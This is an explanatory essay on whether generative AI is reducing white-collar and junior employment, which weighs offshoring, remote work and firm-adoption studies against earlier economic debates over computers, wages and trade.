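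A company can offshore work without dismissing anyone. It can replace people who leave its Chicago office with recruits in Hyderabad, or keep the Chicago office the same size and add all its new jobs in India. Either way, American employment falls short of its baseline without any layoffs being recorded.

The company's worldwide payroll would help to separate offshoring from AI. Let D be its jobs at home, A its jobs abroad and W the total, with asterisks for what each would have been without the cause under study. Then:

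D* − D = (W* − W) + (A − A*)

Suppose a company would have had 1,000 people at home and 200 abroad, but has 940 and 250. It has 60 fewer jobs at home and 50 more abroad, so its worldwide total is only 10 lower. If AI were simply doing the work, most of the 60 jobs would be missing from the worldwide total too. This comparison is only a guide, because a company may add staff in India to serve Indian customers, and its payroll doesn't include work it sends to outside contractors.

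American companies were sending office work to India throughout 2005–19, so the trend used to estimate 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs already reflects any job growth lost to offshoring in those years. Offshoring could explain the gap only if it sped up after 2019.

### What the trade and employment figures show

According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises, 2023* (2025), American multinationals' employment in the United States fell 0.8% in 2023 to 29.9 million, a loss of about 240,000 jobs. Employment at their foreign affiliates rose 0.2% to 14.0 million, a gain of about 30,000. Even if every added foreign job had replaced an American one, offshoring within these companies would explain only about an eighth of the domestic fall.

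These totals combine factories, shops and offices, so cuts at plants elsewhere could hide a shift of office work to India. India had the most staff at majority-owned affiliates, most often in professional, scientific and technical services, according to BEA (2025). The figures also leave out independent contractors such as Infosys, and they stop in 2023, before the gap between coder employment and its baseline visibly opened.

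Trade statistics capture payments to contractors, but they measure dollars, not jobs. In 2024, multinationals accounted for 86% of the selected services imports covered by BEA's *U.S. Multinational Enterprises' Services Trade by Country and Employment Size Class, 2006–2024*. Regular statistics that break this trade down by type of firm don't routinely give the country, so they can't be used to track purchases from India.

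India's software services exports rose by 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the 2025/26 financial year, and its exports to the US rose by about 11% to $119.7 billion, according to Reserve Bank of India figures in *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that multinationals' own centers in India, which do engineering and research for their parent companies, have created about 2.36 million jobs and bring in about $100 billion a year.

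That is about $42,000 per job. At that rate, the extra $12 billion or so of exports to the US would represent roughly 280,000 Indian jobs in a single year. The number of American jobs lost would be smaller, because some of the work would never have been done at American wages, some of the increase is higher prices, and exports were already growing before the pandemic. Still, the number is large enough that offshoring could account for a noticeable part of the white-collar gap. There is also some sign of acceleration. Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026) reports that software services exports have risen from 3.3% of India's GDP before the pandemic to 5.2%.

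Revelio Labs' *American companies are offshoring high paying remote friendly jobs* reports that the number of software engineers employed offshore by US-based multinationals grew 77.6% between 2019 and 2024. That percentage can't be converted into a number of jobs without the 2019 total, and the period begins well before ChatGPT. In a survey of 2,392 professionals at large technology companies, reported in SightsIn Plus' *India emerges as the primary hiring hub for Big Tech in 2026*, 38% said hiring in India was replacing American roles and 23% saw it as complementary. Employees often don't know why their company hires in a particular place, but 28% blamed new limits on H-1B visas, which American employers use to bring in skilled foreigners. Those limits would be a reason to hire in India even without AI.

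Employment in India could also help distinguish offshoring from AI. If American companies are moving work there, Indian employment in that work should rise, and if AI is doing the work, Indian workers should be among the first to lose jobs. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues in Fortune that AI can't be displacing office workers on a large scale, because unemployment in India and the Philippines has fallen since 2021. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and national unemployment rates depend on much besides outsourcing. The export figures are more informative, but they are mixed. IT services grew by 12%, while exports of outsourced business processes, such as call centers and claims handling, hardly grew. The outsourcing company TCS has also cut about 12,200 jobs. AI may be taking over the simplest outsourced work while more skilled work continues to move to India.

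### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work can reduce junior hiring without any work moving abroad. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that beginners are worth hiring partly because they learn from colleagues and later become experienced staff. When a team works from home, beginners learn more slowly and supervising them takes more of the senior staff's time, so employers have reason to hire people who already know the job.

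Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires, mostly from online professional profiles, and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its postings in 2021–22 that offered at least one day a week or so of remote or hybrid work. The rank correlation between this measure and the AI scores from *GPTs are GPTs* was 0.77. They then estimated how much the junior share of new hires changed in 2023–25 for each additional standard deviation of exposure, first with each measure alone and then with both together. The changes are in percentage points:

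| Comparison | Exposure to | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed occupations by state | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Detailed occupations by state | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Broad occupations by firm | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Broad occupations by firm | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The AI estimate shrinks because a regression that leaves out remote work credits AI with part of remote work's effect:

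AI estimate alone = AI estimate together + (remote-work estimate together × b)

Here b is how much remote-work exposure rises with each unit of AI exposure. In the first comparison b must be about 0.65, since −0.41 − 1.42 × 0.65 is about −1.34. By this arithmetic, more than two thirds of the apparent effect of AI comes from remote work.

Lambert and Schindler also matched units with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. They found that where employers had offered remote jobs in 2021–22, the junior share of hires and of postings later fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more. In simulations, random error in the AI scores produced their result only when the error was implausibly large. The result is less secure when they classify jobs by whether people could do them at home, using an index by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. With this index, two of the three AI measures had larger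 estimates than remote work in the firm-level data on new hires, though one was only barely larger. AI exposure also remained significant in the UK state-level comparison of hires.

This may be because the main measure records the remote work that employers offered in 2021–22, at the height of the hiring boom. Companies desperate for staff may have offered it to attract workers, then hired fewer beginners once they had too many people. If so, the measure would include some of the effect of overhiring.

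The effect of remote work could include offshoring. A company that has learned to manage a remote team within the United States can more easily add people in India, and junior work may be the first to move abroad. Lambert and Schindler treat the similar timing in four countries as a sign of a common shock, but all four are rich English-speaking countries, where Blinder thought the potential for offshoring was greatest. Their data on domestic hires can't show whether a company passed over a beginner because training is hard at a distance or because it hired someone abroad.

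### The reply from the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work when comparing young workers in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap was −0.179 without controls, −0.152 with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and −0.173 with Dingel and Neiman's. Both controlled estimates remained clearly significant, and remote work explains at most about a seventh of the gap in these data.

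Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth in exposed jobs among occupations that people can't do remotely, which include tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. This slowdown is harder to attribute to working from home. It is weaker evidence against offshoring, since a clerk may have to be in the office only because the paper is there. Once a company scans its invoices, someone abroad can process them, and Blinder gave billing clerks an offshorability score of 90. Brynjolfsson and colleagues claim only that outsourcing and remote work are not the sole explanation.

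The disagreement probably comes from the data more than the method. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's specification as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires at ADP's clients. One difference is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority level that Revelio Labs infers from job titles and work histories. A 24-year-old hired as an "associate" could be junior only under the first definition.

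The two sources also cover different people. The payroll records cover ADP's mostly large American clients, while the other source uses online profiles, which many workers never post or fill in late. Lambert and Schindler left out occupations in education, social services and protective services, among others, and their data end in 2025. The main payroll estimate measures the number of young people employed, whereas the junior share of hires can fall just because a company recruits more senior staff. More senior hiring isn't the whole explanation, since Lambert and Schindler find entry-level hires down by 14% to 29% across the four countries, but its effect on the share makes their percentages a poor guide to how many jobs are missing.

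### When one cause helps another

Remote work may also have made it easier for companies to adopt AI. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines could read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) studies this link by looking for generative AI skills and tools in firms' job postings.

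If that is right, the strongest part of Lambert and Schindler's case becomes harder to interpret. The employers that offered remote jobs in 2021–22 may have later cut junior hiring because they also adopted AI. Matching employers on AI exposure doesn't rule this out, because exposure depends on the kind of work they do, and Lambert and Schindler had no comparable measure of adoption.

AI could make offshoring easier by helping engineers abroad understand a company's code and communicate across time zones. Suppose a company would hire 100 entry-level American workers a year without AI or offshoring. With either one alone, it would hire 95. With both, it would hire 75, because managers would trust the overseas team with harder work. Removing either AI or offshoring would then restore 20 jobs, so adding the two effects together gives 40 jobs, though only 25 are missing.

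Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms, most of which employed technical workers in India. They compared firms that had an early opportunity to buy GitHub Copilot with firms whose opportunity came later, and found no evidence that adopting it shifted hiring toward India. If anything, hiring slowed a little more there than at home, as one would expect if offshore teams do more of the well-defined coding that AI can take over. But their data end in June 2025, and the agents that companies use now may affect offshoring differently than Copilot did then.

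## Does comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not settle the cause?

Exposure indices can't show which employers use AI, so a growing number of studies compare adopters, meaning firms that report using AI, with firms that don't. Suppose two insurers in the same city employ similar people and borrow at similar rates. If only one uses AI, and only that one stops hiring claims clerks, interest rates are unlikely to explain the difference.

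The weakness of this design is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. The first insurer might have bought AI because it had grown too fast in 2021 and needed to cut costs. In that case, a slowdown that was coming anyway would look like an effect of AI. Or it might have bought AI because business was booming and it couldn't recruit fast enough, in which case its growth would hide any jobs that AI removed.

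Raymond and Dillon show how badly this comparison can mislead. The multinationals in their data that later adopted GitHub Copilot were larger than the others and had more software engineers. They also hired far more people in the 2021 boom, and their hiring slowed more sharply in 2022, before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. Comparing adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release gives a 10.1% fall in technical hiring and a 6.7% rise in technical headcount, so the same firms could be used to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. The boom can explain both results, because adopters' hiring had further to fall and the people they had recruited were still on the payroll.

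Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Adopts AI?* that adoption among Danish firms depends more on size, digital systems and workforce than on performance. Past success may therefore not be what leads firms to adopt, but comparing adopters with other firms could still mislead, because large firms with many graduates may also respond differently to a boom or a rate increase.

### Danish firms and the path they were on

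Employment adjusts slowly, so researchers need data on firms that adopted AI several years ago, and few surveys asked about AI that early. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped the AI questions from its survey of firms' technology in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from the Danish central bank, could therefore identify the firms that first used AI in 2023. They matched the survey to a register of every wage payment in the country, which gave them each firm's monthly employment.

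The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Bonin and colleagues argue that by then the remaining non-users were no longer a credible comparison group for new adopters, because a firm that still does not use AI may do little office work or be unusual in other ways.

The 2023 adopters were larger than non-adopters and employed more people in exposed occupations. The researchers therefore fitted a trend to each firm's own employment in 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far the firm departed from it. They then compared adopters' departures with those of firms in the same detailed industry in the same month:

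gap = adopters' shortfall from their own path − non-adopters' shortfall from theirs

Suppose an adopter with 100 staff had been growing by 4% a year. On that trend it would have 108 after two years, but it still has 100, which is about 7% short. A non-adopter that also started with 100 and had been growing by 1% a year would have 102 but has 101, which is about 1% short. The adopter's shortfall is about 6 percentage points larger, although it has lost no jobs.

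That is also roughly what Bonin and colleagues found for the average adopter after two years. Most of the gap's detail is in who lost ground:

| Adopters' employment | Gap relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | −6% |
| All adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, late 2025 | −15% |
| Larger adopters | No significant gap |
| Jobs in AI-exposed occupations | −25% |
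| Jobs in other occupations | −7% |

The gap came from reduced hiring. The number of workers with less than two years at an adopter fell about 24% below trend, while separations did not rise. Young graduates fell furthest behind, and wages did not respond. Among the smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the shortfall was among firms with middling or weaker growth. Larger adopters kept their total headcount on trend but moved jobs from exposed occupations to others, so the change would not show up in their total headcount.

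Most adoption studies rely on annual company accounts. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis using such accounts for the same firms, the margin of error ran from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 5%, which includes both the 6% decline and no change.

This makes it harder to interpret studies that find no loss of jobs. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US and found that AI raised labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment. To avoid relying on European managers' choices, they predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms. But other causes that affect the same kinds of firm on both continents could still bias the result. Because they used survey data matched to company accounts, they might not have detected a loss the size of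 the Danish one.

### Can the Danish gap be AI's effect?

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They write that AI use and employment are "likely jointly determined by an overarching strategy". For example, a firm may decide to become leaner and buy AI as part of that plan.

The baseline is another reason for doubt, because the researchers projected each firm's growth in the boom years of 2021 and 2022 forward to late 2025. If future adopters had boomed more than other firms, they would have fallen steadily further behind those projections even without AI, much as they did. For this to explain the whole 11%, growth would have had to slow by just under four percentage points a year more at adopters than at other firms. That is a large difference, but Raymond and Dillon's adopters did go through a sharper boom and slowdown than other firms.

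Before 2023, adopters and non-adopters followed their fitted trends almost identically. This is weaker evidence than it would be in an ordinary event study, because a line fitted to two years of a firm's employment will usually lie close to the data for those years.

The difference between occupations favors AI as an explanation. A return to normal growth would not obviously explain why exposed jobs fell so much further behind than other jobs, unless adopters had overhired mainly in exposed occupations. But there was also a 7% shortfall in the other occupations. Firms with fewer office workers may need fewer people to support them, or adopters may have been slowing down for reasons unrelated to AI.

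The gap also looks large compared with how much time AI saves. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers turned every saved hour into fewer staff, employment would fall by about 2%. That average includes people who never use AI, so the savings at adopters are probably larger, but they would have to be about seven times as large to explain a 15% shortfall at small firms. Employers may also be hiring less because they expect AI to do more soon. About half of the Danish adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable.

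The estimates have also changed. *Prompting Change* (2026), a June presentation by the same researchers, put the decline at about 8% over two years, or about 14% after reweighting non-adopters to resemble adopters in size, hours and pay. It reported a similar pattern when weighting larger firms more heavily, which is difficult to reconcile with September's finding that larger adopters had no gap.

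### Another Danish study finds no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also studied Denmark and found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for workers or workplaces. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to monthly government records up to December 2024, according to the Rockwool Foundation Berlin's summary. They also compared workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use with those where employers didn't. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that an earlier version of the study ruled out effects larger than about 1%.

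Much of the difference between the two Danish studies comes from what they measure. If a firm leaves a post empty, its existing staff may keep working the same hours for the same pay, and the person it didn't hire may find a similar job elsewhere. Bonin and colleagues also found no change in wages. A worker-level study can therefore find no effect even when a firm's employment is falling steadily further below its earlier trend.

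The studies do disagree about young workers' jobs, however. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but that the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. If AI were the cause, the decline should be larger where employers promote it.

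Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop at the end of 2024 and the gap the central bank found nearly doubled during 2025. The studies also define adoption differently. An employer can encourage chatbot use without changing how it staffs a department, and employees elsewhere may use chatbots without being asked. If many people in the comparison group already use AI, the two groups will look more alike than if none did. A study of workers also gives more weight to large employers, where Bonin and colleagues found no overall gap.

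None of this establishes that AI caused the central bank's gap. Both studies could be right if the small firms that adopted AI in 2023 were slowing down anyway.

### Junior jobs at American adopters

The United States has no comparable register, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for adopters in job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build or run generative AI in the firm's own work. They used a language model to exclude advertisements that only mentioned AI. By March 2025 they had found 10,433 adopters among 281,000 firms. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms and had about 16% of the jobs.

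One study of online professional profiles found that junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to non-adopters in the six quarters from the start of 2023. The two groups' junior employment had moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Senior employment at adopters kept rising. Comparing junior with senior jobs at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, also gave a decline of about 9%. Separations of junior staff fell too, so the decline came from a large drop in hiring.

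The speed of the drop is surprising, since few firms could have reorganized around AI by early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to take over junior work soon, but they can't test this with their data. Firms acting on that expectation might have been expected to cut back before their first integrator advertisement, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found no significant change in junior employment in the two years before it and a decline beginning about two quarters afterward.

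The lack of an earlier decline is good evidence against a problem already under way at these firms, but a decision to restructure could still have produced both the advertisement and the hiring cuts. Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether junior employment at adopters responded differently to past changes in monetary policy, and found no sign that it did.

Their definition of adoption leaves out firms whose employees use AI without any formal effort to integrate it. Counting these firms as non-adopters would tend to make the estimated effect too small. There are probably many such firms. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms actively used AI (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

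### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firms, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted that AI would raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

This differs less from the Danish central bank's results than it seems, because a survey average of nearly zero can include large changes at a few firms. At most 15% of the Danish firms had adopted AI by 2023. If all of those firms fell 11% behind and the rest were unaffected, the average shortfall across firms would be less than 2%. The share of all jobs missing would be even smaller, because larger adopters had no gap.

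Executives' reports are also weak evidence about missing growth, since few executives would notice jobs that no department asked to fill. Still, if AI typically left small adopters with 15% fewer employees than they would otherwise have had, more of their managers would probably have noticed.

Executives' forecasts don't match the Danish pattern either, in which it was the small adopters that fell behind. The 734 executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) expected AI to cause small overall job losses in the near term. Those at larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while those at smaller companies were more likely to expect to hire technical staff.

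### Adoption dates that managers did not choose

Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews to separate the effect of AI from firms' choices about adopting it. All the firms in their sample already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and managing code, and met GitHub's sales staff at regular reviews. Large companies need lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers to approve new software, and a review brings them together. A firm with a review in early 2023 could therefore adopt Copilot more easily than one with a review late that year. The firms had set these dates before Copilot for businesses existed, so the dates should have little to do with how many people a firm was about to hire.

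A year after the review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their technical hiring was 0.079 log points, or 7.6%, lower. Most of the reviewed firms did not adopt because of the review, so the researchers divided one number by the other to get the effect on those that did:

effect of adopting = −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41 log points, or a fall of about 34%

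The quarterly version of the calculation gives a fall of 29%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. The estimated fall for junior software engineers is roughly 40%, with no clear change for experienced engineers.

The checks are more convincing than the precision of the estimates. Contract reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot was available, which suggests that the reviews did not simply coincide with annual budget cuts. Reviews in 2023 did not affect the hiring of accountants, which would have fallen if the firms had frozen recruitment generally. Separations did not rise. These results are hard to attribute to interest rates or overhiring, which affected firms with early and late reviews alike.

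The same data also show why headcount is a poor guide to changes in hiring. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means about 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, which is 2% of the technical workforce. Raymond and Dillon estimated a 1.6% decline in headcount, too small to distinguish from zero. Larger firms in Denmark could also be hiring noticeably fewer beginners while their total employment stays on trend.

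Meng and Chen cite another study of Copilot, in which adoption is associated with more entry-level hiring of software engineers. If expanding firms tend to buy Copilot first, a comparison that doesn't fully account for this could easily produce such a result. Raymond and Dillon's method is more reliable, but their results cover only one early coding tool at large, established companies that adopted it sooner because of a review. They therefore can't confirm the Danish result for small firms.

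### Firms that do not adopt can be affected too

Even a perfect experiment on AI adoption would miss its effects on other firms if it measured only adopters against non-adopters. Suppose AI lets one insurer offer cheaper policies. It takes customers from a rival and hires 5 more people, while the rival employs 10 fewer. The comparison shows the adopter gaining 15 jobs relative to its rival, although the two firms together have 5 fewer jobs. The comparison can also exaggerate a loss, as it can between exposed and less exposed jobs, if the rival hires the graduates that the adopter no longer wants. Bonin and colleagues found that shrinking adopters employ too few people to affect national employment, and attributed only about a quarter of the decline in AI-exposed industries to adoption.

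Expectations about AI can also reduce hiring at firms that haven't adopted it. A company that leaves junior posts empty because it expects to use AI next year still counts as a non-adopter today. The measured hiring gap between adopters and non-adopters would then be too small, and zero if both groups had cut back equally.

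## How were earlier disputes over computers and jobs argued and settled?

Economists faced much the same difficulty with computers from the 1980s onward. Computers spread among certain kinds of workers while imports rose and the supply of graduates changed, and nobody could observe what the labor market would have been like without computers. Much of the early argument concerned pay rather than the number of jobs. Economists wanted to know why college graduates earned 38% more than high school graduates in 1979 but 55% more in 1989.

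### Computers, pencils and pay

Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, offered some of the first direct evidence. Krueger used government household surveys that had asked people in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 24.6% to 37.4% in those five years. The method was a regression of this form:

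log(wage) = effects of schooling, experience and so on + α × C

C is 1 for people who use a computer at work and 0 for everyone else, so α is roughly the percentage wage premium for using one. In 1989 users earned 38% more an hour than non-users. The premium was about 20% when Krueger compared people with similar schooling, experience and other characteristics, and about 11% within detailed occupations and industries.

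Krueger then used the premium to explain part of the growing return to education. An extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.6% in 1984 and 8.6% in 1989, an increase of one percentage point. With computer use held constant, the return rose by 0.6 points, from 6.9% to 7.5%. On these figures, the spread of computers among educated workers accounts for the other 0.4 points, or 40% of the increase. Krueger's published estimate was between a third and a half.

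Krueger tested in several ways the objection that employers gave computers to people who would have been well paid anyway. People who used a computer only at work earned about 18% more than those who used none, while people who used one only at home earned about 7% more. If computer use just identified able people, the two premiums should have been closer. Krueger also found a premium after controlling for test scores and school grades in a separate survey of young high school graduates. Among secretaries, who all did similar work, the premium was 6% in 1984 and 9% in 1989.

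However, sales representatives who used computers earned no more than those who didn't. Among computer tasks, email was associated with the largest pay premium. Krueger thought this was probably because senior executives used it. Their pay didn't depend on sending email, so at least part of the measured premium came from who the users were.

*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) tested that suspicion with three large German surveys that asked workers about many tools besides computers. The wage premium for using a computer was very similar in Germany and the United States, but DiNardo and Pischke also found large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and for working while sitting down.

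Nobody thinks that an employer would raise a warehouse worker's pay by 10% after handing over a pencil. The measured premium for any tool has two parts:

measured premium = what the tool adds to pay + what its users would have earned extra anyway

Using a pencil has almost no effect on pay, so the pencil premium estimates how much more pencil users would earn anyway. If it is nearly as large as the computer premium, computers may have added little to pay. The test shows that this regression would have produced a premium whether or not computers raised pay. It doesn't rule out some effect from computers, because pencil users and computer users are not exactly the same people.

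The pencil comparison doesn't explain some of Krueger's evidence as well. He telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities, and 83 of them answered at least some of his questions. They put the typical pay of a secretary with computer skills at $12.77 an hour, compared with $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them. Most agencies also paid to train the people they placed, which would make little sense if employers didn't value computer skills. But the agencies were giving their impressions, and a premium for word processing in 1991 doesn't explain the pay of graduates in general.

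Research on the pay of computer users largely stopped after the pencil result, according to *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007), which reopened the question with a newer round of the same German survey. Few economists now treat the original premium as the value of computer skills.

The pencil test also applies to AI exposure indices. An index of how much each occupation uses pencils or chairs would rank accountants above roofers, as the AI indices do. Young workers in the top fifth of occupations on that index have probably fallen behind in employment since 2022 too. But a pencil index couldn't reproduce the finding that losses are larger in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI.

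### When inequality rose and when computers spread

The pencil result discredited one piece of evidence, but many economists still thought computers had raised the demand for educated workers. They called this skill-biased technical change, meaning technology that makes skilled workers more valuable relative to others. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger estimated that computers might explain as much as 30% to 50% of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*

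Economists can't observe that demand. They infer it from pay and from the number of graduates:

growth in relative pay = (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) / σ

σ measures how easily employers can substitute graduates for other workers. Suppose σ is 1.5, graduates' relative pay rises by 1% a year and their relative numbers grow by 2.5% a year. Relative demand for graduates must then have grown by 1.5 × 1 + 2.5, or 4% a year. If σ were 2, the figure would be 4.5%. Like missing job growth, the estimate is a remainder, so it includes every reason that employers wanted more graduates.

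In *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), David Card and John DiNardo argued that the timing did not fit the computer explanation, because wage inequality stabilized in the 1990s while computers kept improving and spreading. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, puts most of the growth in inequality since 1979 in the early 1980s. According to figures Krueger cited, fewer than 10% of American workplaces had a personal computer in 1984 and more than 35% had one in 1989, so most of the increase in inequality came before most of the computers arrived. Critics favored other causes, particularly the minimum wage, which lost much of its value to inflation in the 1980s.

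Autor, Katz and Kearney, in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008), replied that the overall figure hid two different trends. The gap between high earners and the middle kept widening after the 1980s, while the gap between the middle and low earners stopped widening. A lower minimum wage could help explain why the gap at the bottom widened early on, but it could hardly explain why high earners kept pulling away from the middle.

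The first version of skill-biased technical change couldn't explain this split either, because it predicted that workers at each skill level would gain on those just below them. Its defenders revised the theory to say that computers replace routine work such as bookkeeping and assembly, which tends to be in the middle of the pay scale, but not professional work at the top or personal services at the bottom. Employment should then grow at both ends and shrink in the middle, a pattern called job polarization.

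Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt disputed this version in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with links to labor unions. They showed that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking, and high-wage ones growing, since at least the 1950s. Inequality fell in some of those decades and rose in others. CEPR, the think tank where Schmitt worked, argued that the steady shift in occupations, "something that didn't change," was hard to blame for the changes in inequality.

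A steady trend can still cause a change if something else stops offsetting it. Goldin and Katz found that demand for educated workers did not grow especially fast after 1980, but growth in their supply slowed considerably. In the equation above, suppose demand grows by 4% a year throughout, and growth in supply slows from 4% to 2.5%. The pay gap, which had been constant, then widens by 1% a year without any change in technology. Computers could still be part of the cause, since the gap wouldn't have widened if demand had grown more slowly. But by Goldin and Katz's account, the new development after 1980 was the slower growth in the supply of educated workers.

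The payroll data on young workers raise the same problem, since their gap widened about as fast before ChatGPT's release as after it.

Mishel and his co-authors had stronger evidence from the 2000s, when employment grew in low-wage occupations relative to others, but not in high-wage ones, so there was no polarization. Service occupations, such as food preparation and cleaning, gained most of their extra share of employment in that decade, when their wages were falling. Their wages had risen in the late 1990s, when their share was flat. If computers had raised demand for these workers, their pay and employment should have risen together.

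They also found that most of the rise in wage inequality occurred among people in the same detailed occupation. A theory about which occupations grow and shrink can't explain much of that rise.

In 2014 Autor, a leading developer of the polarization theory, presented a paper at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference. According to EPI's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States*, the paper found no job polarization in the 2000s and no necessary connection between polarization in jobs and in wages. EPI opposed the theory, but analyses published by the theory's supporters in 2010 and 2012 had already shown the same pattern.

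Economists on both sides now accept that the simple version of skill-biased technical change does not fit the 1990s and later. Many still consider technology a major cause of inequality, a view that EPI continues to reject in *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*.

### Trade or technology?

In American manufacturing, the pay of nonproduction workers, mostly office staff, had risen relative to that of production workers. Robert Feenstra and Gordon Hanson tried to separate the effects of computers and foreign suppliers on this change. In *Globalization, Outsourcing, and Wage Inequality*, they estimated that outsourcing, by which they meant American firms' imports of parts and other inputs, could account for 31% to 51% of the increase in demand for skilled workers in manufacturing.

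Their later estimates gave computers a larger role. In the main estimate of the version published in 1999, *The Impact Of Outsourcing And High-Technology Capital On Wages*, computers explained about 35% of the rise in nonproduction workers' relative pay and outsourcing about 15%.

An earlier draft, *Productivity Measurement and the Impact of Trade and Technology on Wages*, ranked the causes differently depending on one assumption, even with the same data and period. Under the assumption that an industry's prices did not depend on its productivity, the most important cause was high-technology equipment other than computers. Without that assumption, computers came first, with an effect 50% greater than that of outsourcing. Dropping the assumption is more realistic, since an industry that produces more cheaply usually lowers its prices.

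The results depended even more on how researchers measured computers. In their textbook *International Economics*, Feenstra and Alan Taylor report that when the researchers measured high-technology equipment as a share of each industry's capital stock, it explained 29% to 32% of the rise in relative pay, and outsourcing explained 21% to 27%. When the researchers used the equipment's share of new investment instead, the figures were 99% and 12%. Firms replace computers often, so computers make up much more of what a firm buys each year than of what it owns. Economists could defend either measure, but outsourcing looks nearly as important as technology under the first and much less important under the second.

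Economists made more progress when they stopped dividing up national totals and compared places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), compared local labor markets across the United States between 1980 and 2007. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in employment = a + b₁ × exposure to Chinese imports + b₂ × share of routine work

A place's exposure to imports depends on which industries it started with. If 20% of a town's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by $10,000 for every furniture worker in the country, the town's exposure is $2,000 a worker. A town without a furniture factory has no exposure from that industry, even if its firms buy just as many computers. The share of routine work measures how much of a place's employment computers could take over.

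This works only if the two kinds of exposure occur in different places. The same three economists had checked this in *The Geography of Trade and Technology Shocks in the United States* (2013) and found that a place's exposure to one was largely unrelated to its exposure to the other. If all the furniture towns had also employed many clerks, b₁ and b₂ would have been as hard to separate as AI and remote work are now.

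Employment fell significantly in places exposed to Chinese imports, especially in manufacturing and among people without college degrees. In places with a lot of routine work, the middle of the job distribution shrank, but total employment didn't fall. The effect of trade grew in the 2000s as imports accelerated, while the effect of computers seemed to move from factory production to information processing in offices.

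The result for computers is weaker than it sounds because b₂ only compares places with one another, so it would not capture any loss that computers caused everywhere. This method is better at finding the effects of trade, since Chinese competition was concentrated in certain towns while computers reached every part of the country.

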